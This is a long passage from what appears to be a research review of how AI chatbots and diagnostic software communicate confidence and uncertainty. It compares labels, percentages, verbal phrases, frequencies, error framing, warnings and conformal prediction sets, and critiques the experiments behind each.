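Chatbot users want to know how confident a chatbot is in its answers but seldom ask. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. When the topic was health, 79% said it was important to know if a chatbot was not confident in its answer, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources, which is probably sensible because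 language models often overstate their confidence.

### Five ways to mark a chatbot's answer

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates under a given force, or how much labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, doctors recommend. Half the versions of the answer were right and half were wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot also included one of the following:

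- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- icons of the sources and a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the accuracy of the answer and their trust in the chatbot's responses on scales from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

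Initial trust was highest with labels, followed by source icons, and lowest with percentages. The differences from percentages were small, at 0.13 standard deviations for labels and 0.16 for source icons. The figure for source icons is larger despite their lower average because the researchers standardised each comparison separately. No format differed significantly from having no indicator. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer had a significant effect on trust, but they trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones.

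People may have trusted answers with percentages less because of the particular numbers shown. "High confidence" could suggest more than 85%, and 30% implies that the answer is probably wrong, which "low confidence" does not, so the lower trust may have been justified. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, which shows that people can prefer a format that leads them to trust an answer less.

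Participants who saw a confidence indicator of any kind gave answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 when the confidence shown was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference between right and wrong answers was equally small, again 3.77 compared with 3.62. The researchers had paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so the indicator gave no information about accuracy. It still influenced participants about as much as the content of the answer did.

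Participants' trust also fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, perhaps partly because they had trusted it more to begin with. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to understate confidence, since people judge confident errors harshly. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but in the city-photo experiment in the previous section, understated confidence led people to reject more correct advice.

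Participants gave the medical answer lower ratings for trust and accuracy than the gardening answer, with or without a confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators had less effect on medical questions. Their analysis of the accuracy ratings does not support this, because the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between the three topics.

The experiment does not show whether any of these formats improves reliance. Participants had no decision to make and could not open a source or look anything up. Someone who rates her trust at 3 out of 5 might either take the dose on the screen or call a pharmacist. Each participant also saw only one answer, so the researchers could not observe whether the same person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The indicators were no guide to accuracy, so they could not have helped anyone do this. The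 effects of format vanished after the reveal, but this has little bearing on everyday use, where people usually have to act before they know whether the answer is right.

### Words and numbers for the same chance

A chatbot can also express its confidence in words such as "likely". In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested whether people act differently when the same probability is given in words instead of a number. Their experiment used lotteries and involved no AI, but it measured choices that affected participants' earnings, which trust ratings do not.

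The 200 participants, all from the UK, each drew tickets from five urns. A winning ticket was worth 200 pence and a losing one nothing. Before each draw, 51 participants saw the chance of winning as a percentage, and the other 149 saw a phrase that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses in its reports. Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer generated a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket for that amount if the offer was above the named price. Participants did best to name what the ticket was worth to them, because a higher price could make them miss a good offer and a lower one could make them sell for too little. Only one of the five rounds counted towards their pay.

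The group that saw words later said what percentage each phrase meant to them. The table shows the averages for all participants, with prices in pence. The expected value is the ticket's average payout if the intended probability is right.

| Phrase | Intended chance | Participants' average translation | Expected value | Price with number | Price with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 10% | 2 | 75 | 76 |
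| Unlikely | 25% | 27% | 50 | 98 | 89 |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 47% | 100 | 120 | 109 |
| Likely | 75% | 69% | 150 | 154 | 140 |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 92% | 198 | 173 | 163 |

The average translations were mostly close to the intended numbers, but individual ones varied widely. "Likely" meant anything from 25% to 100%. Some of the difference in price could therefore have come from people who underestimated their chances.

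Bodenberger and Thommes removed most of this effect by comparing the number group only with people who had translated the phrase roughly as intended, after adjusting for age and gender. Words still lowered the price by 14 pence at 50% and by 23 pence at 75%, but made no significant difference at the other three levels. The estimates are imprecise because the matched sample for "likely" contained only 61 people from the word group. Based on the standard errors, the plausible ranges are about 0 to 28 pence at 50% and 3 to 44 pence at 75%.

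The proposed explanation is ambiguity aversion, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In his example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the first urn, although they have no reason to think the second offers worse odds. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% is in a similar position, because she can't be sure the sender meant that. This doubt should not lower the price if her average estimate is still 75%, because the expected value is the same.

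Lower prices were not always worse decisions. At 50%, people who saw the number asked for more than the ticket's expected value. Using words instead brought the average price closer to that value at 50%, but moved it further away at 75%.

If the result carries over to AI, people will rely less on an answer described as "likely" right than on one given 75% confidence, even if they understand both correctly. They might then check more often, which would help if the model is overconfident but waste effort if it is accurate. But unlike someone using an AI's answer, the holder of a lottery ticket can't investigate further and has no opinion of her own about whether it will win.

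Words also make a system harder to test. The IPCC defines "likely" as 66 to 100%, so an AI following this definition would use the same word for answers with a one-in-three chance of error and for answers that are certain. Without a definition, nobody could check whether its "likely" was calibrated. Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier research in which people preferred to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words, partly because vague words protect their credibility when a forecast turns out wrong. A company that replaces its chatbot's percentages with words would gain the same protection.

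### Counts out of a hundred

Many risk communication researchers recommend frequencies, such as "72 out of 100", because they name the group the number refers to. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared frequencies with percentages by asking 50 people without medical training to judge whether each of 15 photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final one. They received no feedback.

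The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. The first group saw no confidence figure. The second saw the model's raw confidence, which averaged 88%, higher than the AI's 80% accuracy on the 15 photographs. The third saw a corrected percentage, which averaged 80%. The fourth saw the corrected confidence as a frequency.

| Format | Did people switch to the AI's answer more often at higher confidence? | Switches to wrong advice, out of all chances to do so |
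|---|---|---|
| No figure | no | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | no | 12 of 24 |
| Corrected percentage | no | 14 of 23 |
| Corrected frequency | yes | 12 of 21 |

Only participants who saw frequencies followed the AI more often when it was more confident. This fits the income experiment, which also used frequencies. The frequency group also did better when participants and the AI made the same mistake. The AI's agreement made people who saw no confidence figure more certain of their wrong answer, by an average of 13 points out of 100, while certainty fell by 2.5 points in the frequency group.

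The frequency wording may have exaggerated the differences between cases. For a mole that the AI rated harmless with 72% confidence, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 such moles harmless, and that 51 of those 72 really would be. This is a strange description, because an AI that is 72% confident in "harmless" would give that answer for all 100 such moles, and 72 of them would be harmless. The 51 comes from multiplying 100 by the confidence twice, so this number falls faster than the confidence does. It is about 90 at 95% confidence and 36 at 60%. Participants may have responded to this steeper drop rather than to the frequency format. A clearer test would use a sentence like "of 100 moles with this rating, 72 are harmless".

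None of the formats reduced over-reliance, but the experiment gave them little chance to. The AI misread three photographs. On one of them, 88% of participants made the same mistake at first, so only 6 people could switch from a right answer to the wrong one. Of the 86 chances to follow wrong advice, 43 came from a single photograph of a cancer that the AI called harmless with 94% raw confidence, and 37 came from one that it misread at 82%. Someone who understood the 94% figure perfectly, in any format, would have had good reason to accept the AI's answer.

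The study was also small, with 13 people in each of the three groups that saw a figure and 11 in the group that did not. Participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% at the end, so most would have done better by following the AI's answer every time. They did not rate the frequencies as easier to understand than the percentages. Percentages did influence people's judgements in the city-photo and dot experiments.

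### Doubt in a language model's own words

A language model can express doubt in the answer itself, without a separate label or number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the search engine's answers began with a first-person expression such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. The effect depended strongly on the wording.

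Other evidence also suggests that small changes in wording matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductory phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The results for individual phrases are probably rough, since all of them are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 responses. But a developer who lets a model use "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" interchangeably may unintentionally be changing how often users rely on its answers.

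Doubt is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Many chatbots instead carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a warning and two other measures, one of which highlighted uncertain words, with 400 people. Participants answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answers. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally also reduced useful reliance. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions. Because such a warning is the same for every answer, it can't show which advice is wrong. It may have made people read the reasoning more carefully, which would help less with the beans because that advice offers less reasoning to examine.

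A model may also have information about its own reliability that never reaches the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of it gets lost. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini on trivia, and calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

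The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for the first two models and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. Participants' estimates had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for each model, not much better than chance. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, on the multiple-choice questions mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap and the difference in calibration the calibration gap.

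The calibration gap may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The two models in the multiple-choice task were right only about half the time, so participants who expected the accuracy the models have on an ordinary mix of questions would have overestimated them for that reason alone. The discrimination gap is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because it depends on which answers participants trusted more, regardless of how high their estimates were overall.

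In a second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that varied in length and expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Participants' estimates rose with the expressed confidence for all three models. Participants were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in those with short ones (34 words), and least confident in bare answers. The longer text did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. More detailed chatbot explanations may therefore raise users' trust without giving them a better basis for it.

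Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two cut-offs and kept only the estimates from cases where the participant had seen the matching phrase, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was below the lower cut-off. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation using existing data, so nobody worked with a chatbot whose words consistently matched its confidence.

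In the multiple-choice task, matching the words to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but did not make the answers they chose more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like many participants in the income experiment, they had no better answer of their own when the AI's confidence was low. Wording that signals low confidence would be more useful to someone who could open a textbook or ask an expert.

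All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently, so both gaps could have changed. Warren and colleagues provide indirect evidence that people still find it hard to judge a chatbot by its text alone. Participants in their 2025 experiment rated right answers only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones on a five-point scale, although the researchers had prepared these answers themselves.

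Matching words to confidence also requires a model whose confidence reflects how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercially available models were still overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A chatbot that based its wording on such figures would express too little doubt about hard questions, where users are least able to spot a mistake, and too much about easy ones.

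## The same likelihood stated as confidence, as error or as risk

The displays in the previous section mostly gave the chance that an output is right. A developer can also give the chance that it is wrong, call it a risk, or add a warning about harm. When X-ray software reads a film as "no fracture", "92% confident" and "8% chance of error" are equivalent, and the acceptance rule leads to the same decision with either. Other displays change what the doctor knows:

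| Display | Difference from "92% confident" |
|---|---|
| 8% chance of error | only the wording |
| 8% chance of a missed fracture | names the error, which she could infer from the reading |
| High risk | removes the number and may include severity |
| A missed fracture can cause lasting harm | adds severity but gives no likelihood |
| AI can make mistakes | gives no likelihood for this film and no severity |

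"8% chance of error" and "92% confident" state the same likelihood, so if people decide differently depending on which they see, the wording has influenced them. A warning about lasting harm can also change decisions, but it may do so by giving people new information. A parent who thought a missed fracture was a minor inconvenience has good reason to want a second opinion after learning that it can cause lasting harm, even though the chance of error is the same.

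### Success rates and error rates

Psychologists use the term attribute framing for describing the same property in a positive or a negative way. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate. The number was the same in both versions, so misunderstood arithmetic can't easily explain the difference.

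Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) applied the idea to automation. Their participants searched for a signal letter among other letters, using a diagnostic aid described as either 80% correct or 20% incorrect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that the description affected how people used the aid. It also cites work by Kim and Song, who used a desert survival exercise and found no difference between "80% accuracy" and "20% error rate". People who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who read nothing about its performance.

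Vicente and Matute ran a similar comparison with 175 university students. The students played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a mixture of dark and light cells. They practised deciding which colour was more common until they could do it well. An AI then recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on all 10 that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. Afterwards, the students judged another 25 pictures without the AI.

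Before the task, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The researchers had rounded the true error rate of 16.7% to 20%. The table shows how often students misjudged the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Message | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
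| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors protects people better than emphasising its accuracy. The averages favour the error wording, but the evidence is weak. In the second half of the phase with the AI, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without a figure, while the "80% correct" group did not. However, the two informed groups did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.997). That test is strict because it corrects for many comparisons. A simpler calculation from the averages and spreads gives a difference of 7 percentage points in favour of the error wording over the whole phase with the AI, with a plausible range from 19 points in its favour to 5 points against it. A new experiment would need about 300 people per group to reliably detect a true difference of 7 points.

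The students' estimates of the AI's error rate don't suggest that the error wording made the AI look worse, either. At the end, the "20% wrong" group estimated the rate at 27% on average and the "80% correct" group at 35%. Some students in the second group may have entered the 80% they had read instead of an error rate. If about one in seven did, that would explain both the group's higher average and its wider spread of answers.

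Together with Kim and Song's result, the experiment suggests that giving people a figure at all matters more than whether it states the likelihood that the AI is right or that it is wrong. Both figures may have reminded people that the AI makes mistakes, which a description without a figure does not.

Students in the experiment also lost very little by ignoring the AI, because they could see the right answer for themselves in almost every picture. A doctor who can't tell a growth plate from a fracture could lose more. If the software is right in 60% of her disagreements with it, and a new wording leads her to reject its advice in 10 more of every 100 disagreements, at random, she makes 2 more errors per 100.

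It can also be reasonable to respond differently to the two wordings, because people usually choose what to mention for a reason. A customer who reads "20% wrong" on a product may infer that the seller finds the error rate worrying, whereas "80% correct" sounds like a recommendation. Treating the wording as a clue to the seller's opinion is sensible if the seller knows more than the customer. The clue is worthless if a designer chose the wording by habit or a researcher chose it at random.

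### How people weigh probabilities

The acceptance rule assumes that people use probabilities as stated. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, small probabilities have too much influence on people's choices and large ones too little. A common formula for this is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it has in a person's decision, and γ sets the amount of distortion. If γ is 1, there is none. An international survey put γ at 0.71 for Americans.

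With that value, a stated 8% has a weight of about 14%. If a check counts as a loss of 20 and a missed fracture as a loss of 200, accepting the reading has an expected loss of 16, so the doctor should accept it. But if she weighs the 8% like 14%, the expected loss seems to be about 29, and she orders an unnecessary check.

The formula also gives a stated 92% a weight of only 81%. If the doctor sees "92% confident" and assigns the remaining 19% to the possibility of error, she will be more cautious than if she sees "8% chance of error". The same happens at other levels:

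| Actual chance of error | Weight of an error if the display shows confidence | Weight of an error if the display shows the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 8% | 19% | 14% |
| 25% | 36% | 29% |
| 40% | 47% | 40% |

Suppose a miss carries a loss of 120 and a check carries a loss of 20. A doctor who sees "8% chance of error" would give the error a weight of 0.14, making the weighted loss about 17, and would accept the reading. A doctor who sees "92% confident" would give the error a weight of 0.19, making the weighted loss about 23, and would check it. Probability weighting by itself therefore predicts that the error wording makes people less cautious, the opposite of what attribute framing predicts.

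This prediction assumes that people weigh the number they are shown without first converting it into the other. Prospect theory gives each outcome its own weight, and the weights need not add up to 100%. A doctor who converts "92% confident" into "8% chance of error" before deciding would treat the two displays alike. In prospect theory, losses also have more influence than gains of the same size, so a display that draws attention to a loss could make people more cautious for that reason. The value of 0.71 describes the average person's choices in a survey, not a doctor's decisions about X-rays.

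### Adjusting the figure to the reader

If people distort probabilities in a predictable way, a developer could first distort them in the opposite direction. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested this in two online experiments with American participants, one on rain forecasts and one on loans. The researchers trained a neural network for each task and recalibrated its figures, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. They then applied an approximate inverse of the weighting formula.

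In the first experiment, 150 people saw the network's estimated chance of rain for each of 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played bank officers. They read about 20 borrowers, rated how likely they were to approve each loan, saw the network's estimated chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. After each case, participants in both experiments learned what had happened and rated their trust in the system.

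Each participant saw one of five versions: the original figures, the recalibrated figures, either set adjusted for probability weighting, or adjusted figures paired with random outcomes. Each version had 30 participants in the rain experiment and 35 in the loan experiment.

Recalibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the figures. Adding the adjustment made the ratings follow the figures significantly more closely in both experiments, but in the loan experiment the combination was not significantly better than adjusting the uncalibrated figures. Trust did not differ significantly between the four versions with real outcomes.

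The adjustment may produce a closer match because it spreads the figures out. With γ at 0.71, a calibrated 90% has to be shown as about 97% to have a weight of 90%, and the approximate formula used in the experiments raises it to nearly 100%. More extreme figures tend to produce more extreme ratings, which alone could raise the correlation between them. The lower correlation in the version with random outcomes shows that people paid less attention to figures that kept proving wrong, but not that the correction has to have the shape prospect theory predicts. Testing that would have required a version that made the figures equally extreme in some other way.

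A higher correlation between ratings and the figures shown does not necessarily mean better decisions. In the loan experiment, participants gained or lost 10 cents for a rating of 1 or 5 and 5 cents for a rating of 2 or 4, depending on whether the borrower repaid. To earn as much as possible, they should have chosen 5 whenever repayment seemed more likely than not, even at 55%, and 1 whenever it seemed less likely. These ratings would follow the figures less closely than those of someone who chose 3 at 55% and 5 at 95%.

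The network was right about 80% of the time, so a participant who always gave the strongest rating in line with its prediction could expect to earn a bonus of about $1.20. Participants earned far less, $0.31 on average, although this average includes the group with random outcomes, where nobody could expect to earn anything.

Another drawback of the adjustment is that the figure is no longer calibrated. A hospital that checks its records will find that only 90% of readings marked "97% confident" are right, and a doctor who has learned to take figures literally will accept too many of them. People in the dot experiment learned to correct for overconfident figures within 50 trials, so the adjustment could mislead the system's most experienced users.

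A developer would also have to decide which wording to adjust, because adjusting two equivalent statements can give different results. The exact inverse turns 90% confidence into 97%, which implies a 3% chance of error, but it turns a 10% chance of error into about 4.5%.

The rain forecast gave the chance of the bad outcome, and the loan forecast gave the chance of the good one. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the two experiments don't show whether people respond differently to good and bad outcomes.

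### When a risk score changes priorities

A figure for the likelihood of a bad event in the world can influence a decision in two ways. It can correct someone's estimate of that likelihood, and it can change how much she cares about avoiding the event, which is not a matter of accuracy.

In the earlier splinting example, a missed fracture was weighted at 100 and an unnecessary splint at 50, so the doctor should splint if the chance of a fracture is above one-third. If a display headed "fracture risk" leads her to weight a missed fracture at 200, the threshold falls to 50 ÷ (200 + 50), or 20%. She will now splint a wrist with a 25% chance of a fracture, although she has learned nothing about the wrist or the harm from a missed fracture.

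Green and Chen (2021) tested for such a shift in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Their 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or about granting government loans. Risk is only one consideration in both settings, since detention harms the defendant and refusing a loan leaves a need unmet.

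Seeing a risk assessment made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how they used those predictions to make decisions. In the pretrial task, their decisions became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. These changes counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions.

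Whether the shift was a mistake depends on which priorities are right. Someone who thinks officials normally give too little weight to default could welcome it. The objection is that nobody chose it, because a government that introduces a risk score to improve predictions has not decided to lend less. Green and Chen compared people who saw a risk assessment with people who did not, so their result doesn't show whether the word "risk" was responsible. Showing each borrower's chance of repaying might have had the same effect by making repayment the most prominent fact about the case.

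Evidence from medicine suggests that stating a likelihood as success or as failure can change people's decisions. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which doctors were more likely to choose surgery when they saw survival rates than when they saw mortality rates. However, the doctors were judging what a treatment would do, not whether to believe an AI.

### General warnings

Although a general warning can't show which outputs are wrong, it can help people who had assumed that the system was nearly perfect.

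In two further experiments, Vicente and Matute used the tissue task to test such a warning. All participants read that AI recommendations can reduce human error. Some also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The AI was again wrong on one kind of picture, this time the one with 60% dark cells. The first of these experiments had 198 participants, and the second had 243, including a group that read the warning but received no recommendations. The table shows how often people misjudged the pictures on which the AI was wrong.

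| Experiment and phase | Warned | Not warned | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with the AI | 17% | 30% | no such group |
| First, AI switched off | 14% | 28% | no such group |
| Second, with the AI | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Second, AI switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the warning roughly halved these errors. In the second, a replication, it made almost no difference while people were using the AI. An average of the two results, weighted toward the more precise one, suggests a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 16. Even the warned participants in the second experiment were wrong eight times as often as people who worked without the AI.

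Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still stopped people from copying the AI's error later. After the AI was switched off in the second experiment, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, but the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this conclusion has the same weakness as the one about error rates.

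The warning applied equally to the AI's good and bad advice, and accuracy on the other pictures shows the drawback. The AI was right about these pictures, which had 40% dark cells. People without the AI misjudged 13% of them, perhaps because dark cells stand out more. Among people with the AI, warned participants misjudged 5% and the others 3%.

A longer warning can lower trust more reliably. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 American adults' attitudes to using chatbots for health information. Of these, 116 saw only the usual one-line disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of an unsuitable answer. In one, a user who mentions a partner and plans to start a family receives advice for "you and your husband". The cards described either general risks of language models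 or risks specific to health, and half the versions also explained how the models' workings cause those risks. All participants then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot, on topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

People who had read the cards rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 in the other group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones. The explanations had no clear additional effect.

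Participants also rated how confident they were in deciding when to use a chatbot for health information. The researchers had predicted that the cards would raise this confidence, but it was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People had become more sceptical, but they did not feel better able to judge when scepticism was warranted.

But higher confidence would not necessarily have been an improvement. In the group that saw only the disclaimer, people who knew less about language models were more confident about when to rely on them. If someone is confident because they don't know how a chatbot can fail, it is better for them to lose some of that confidence. Among people who knew more, those who had read the cards reported higher confidence than those who had not. They may have been able to use the information, but this result comes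 from one of 15 exploratory tests, and in that many tests chance alone can easily produce a significant result.

The cards made people warier of the chatbot for some purposes than for others. Participants rated how comfortable they were using a chatbot and a traditional search engine for five purposes. After reading the cards, they leaned less towards the chatbot for medical questions and for help with managing an impairment, but they still preferred it for emotional companionship. They may have sensibly judged that a factual mistake matters less in a conversation about loneliness, or they may have failed to recognise the other ways such a conversation can go wrong.

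Zhou and colleagues measured participants' attitudes but did not require them to accept or reject any advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more wrong answers. Participants also rated their trust soon after reading about a series of failures, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The cards changed several things at once. They could raise people's estimates of how often chatbots are wrong, of how much harm an error does, or both. The health-specific cards had a larger effect than the general ones, but they also described different risks, so the larger effect could have come from either estimate or both.

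### A trial that would settle the question

None of these experiments showed two groups the same AI outputs with a figure that varied from case to case, worded as "92% confident" for one group and "8% chance of error" for the other. The first tissue experiment comes closest, but its participants read a single figure about the whole system before they started, so it could not help them choose which outputs to check.

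A suitable trial would use real outputs from a calibrated model and randomly assign participants to one of four displays:

- 92% confident
- 8% chance of error
- 8% risk of a missed fracture
- 8% risk of a missed fracture, which can cause lasting harm

When the software's reading is "fracture", the last two would have to refer to an unnecessary splint and its consequences instead. All four groups would see the same films, with figures ranging from about 50% to 99% confidence. They would give their own reading first, then see the software's and decide whether to accept it, reject it or pay for a check.

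The researchers would also have to fix what each mistake costs participants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if they give participants the information a rational agent would need. Here, that means the payments for right and wrong decisions, the price of a check, and the fact that the figure refers to all films with the same rating. Without this information, two people who treat an 8% chance of error differently may simply disagree about how bad a missed fracture is. Once participants have it, all four displays are equivalent, because the payments settle how much a miss matters. If the fourth group still checked more often, the mention of harm would have influenced them more than the payments justified.

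Comparing the first two displays would also test the theories against each other. Attribute framing predicts more checks with "8% chance of error", while probability weighting predicts more with "92% confident". If both effects exist, they could partly cancel out, so an average difference of zero would not show that people convert one figure into the other. Asking participants afterwards to state the chance of error for a few films would help show whether they make that conversion.

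Researchers should record trust and decisions separately. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) varied how they described an AI's features, not its likelihood of being right. Describing its autonomy positively reduced reliance, while describing its ability to learn positively increased trust. A trial that used only a trust questionnaire could therefore miss a change in behaviour. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, a paper on automated driving, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) note that a system's reliability promotes trust but may make people worse at monitoring it. The films should therefore include some high-confidence errors, which a less attentive participant would miss.

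The framework by Guo and colleagues could then separate two effects. If the error wording only made people check more often, it would change their reliance loss, and whether this helped would depend on how often they had checked before. If it also helped them choose the right films to check, their discrimination loss would fall. The second effect would be more valuable, because a designer can make people check more often by adding a warning.

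The trial would need about 600 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, if participants varied as much as they did in the tissue experiment. Having each person judge more films would reduce this number somewhat. A result close to zero would also be useful if the plausible range was narrow, because designers could then choose whichever wording people understand best.

Half of each group could learn the diagnosis after every film. If the wording affected only people without this feedback, it would be a problem mainly for new users and those who rarely find out whether the software was right.

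## Experiments with uncertainty displays

A doctor who reads "92% confident" or "8% chance of error" learns how likely the software is to be wrong, but not what the right answer might be instead or where the doubt comes from. Uncertainty displays can add this information. The main types, with examples for a sore wrist, are:

| Display | Example | What it adds to a single figure |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Healing will take 3 to 6 weeks | how far off a predicted quantity may be |
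| Distribution | A curve with peaks at 3 and 6 weeks | which values in the range are likely |
| Prediction set | No fracture or growth-plate fracture | the alternatives worth considering |
| Highlighting | A red mark on one sentence of the report | where the doubt lies |
| Source of uncertainty | The software has seen few children under five | why the software is unsure |

### Intervals and distributions

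A confidence figure suits answers that are either right or wrong. A predicted quantity is nearly always slightly wrong, so it is more useful to know how large the error might be. An interval gives a range that should contain the true value at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested 95% intervals with nurses and shift planners, using a prototype that forecast a hospital ward's need for nurses over the next 30 days. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals and were less confident in their decisions when they saw them. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain. But the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study can't show whether participants' doubts matched the quality of the forecasts.

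Even a planner who understands an interval may not get what she needs from it. Suppose the forecast for a shift is six nurses, with a 95% interval from five to eight, and being one nurse short is three times as bad as having one too many. She should then choose the staffing level that has a 75% chance of being enough, because

3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

The 95% interval doesn't show the 75% level. If the remaining 5% is split equally between the two sides, the interval's upper end would be enough about 97.5% of the time, so scheduling eight nurses would be too cautious. She could read the 75% level from a distribution.

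In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) studied how 17 lay people used house price predictions with and without information about their spread. According to Rollwagen and colleagues' summary, the added information made people reason more deliberately and so rely less on the system when they shouldn't. This explanation is plausible, since a distribution takes some effort to read. But the study was small and qualitative, so it can't reliably estimate the size of the effect. People who slow down may also start to doubt good predictions.

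### How conformal prediction builds a set

When a question has several possible answers, a developer can use conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose software sorts wrist X-rays into four diagnoses: no fracture, growth-plate fracture, buckle fracture (a bulge on one side of the bone) and complete fracture. The developer wants the sets to contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time.

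She first takes films with known diagnoses that she did not use in training. Nine are enough for an illustration, although developers often use thousands. Each film receives a score:

score = 1 − probability the software gave to the right diagnosis

A high score means that the software did badly on that film. In order, the nine scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.19, 0.28, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. If n is the number of films and α the error rate she is willing to accept, the cut-off is the score at position

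k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.80. For a new film, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.80 or less, or equivalently, a probability of at least 20%.

| New film | No fracture | Growth-plate | Buckle | Complete | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | no fracture |
| B | 75% | 22% | 2% | 1% | no fracture, growth-plate |
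| C | 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% | no fracture, growth-plate, buckle |

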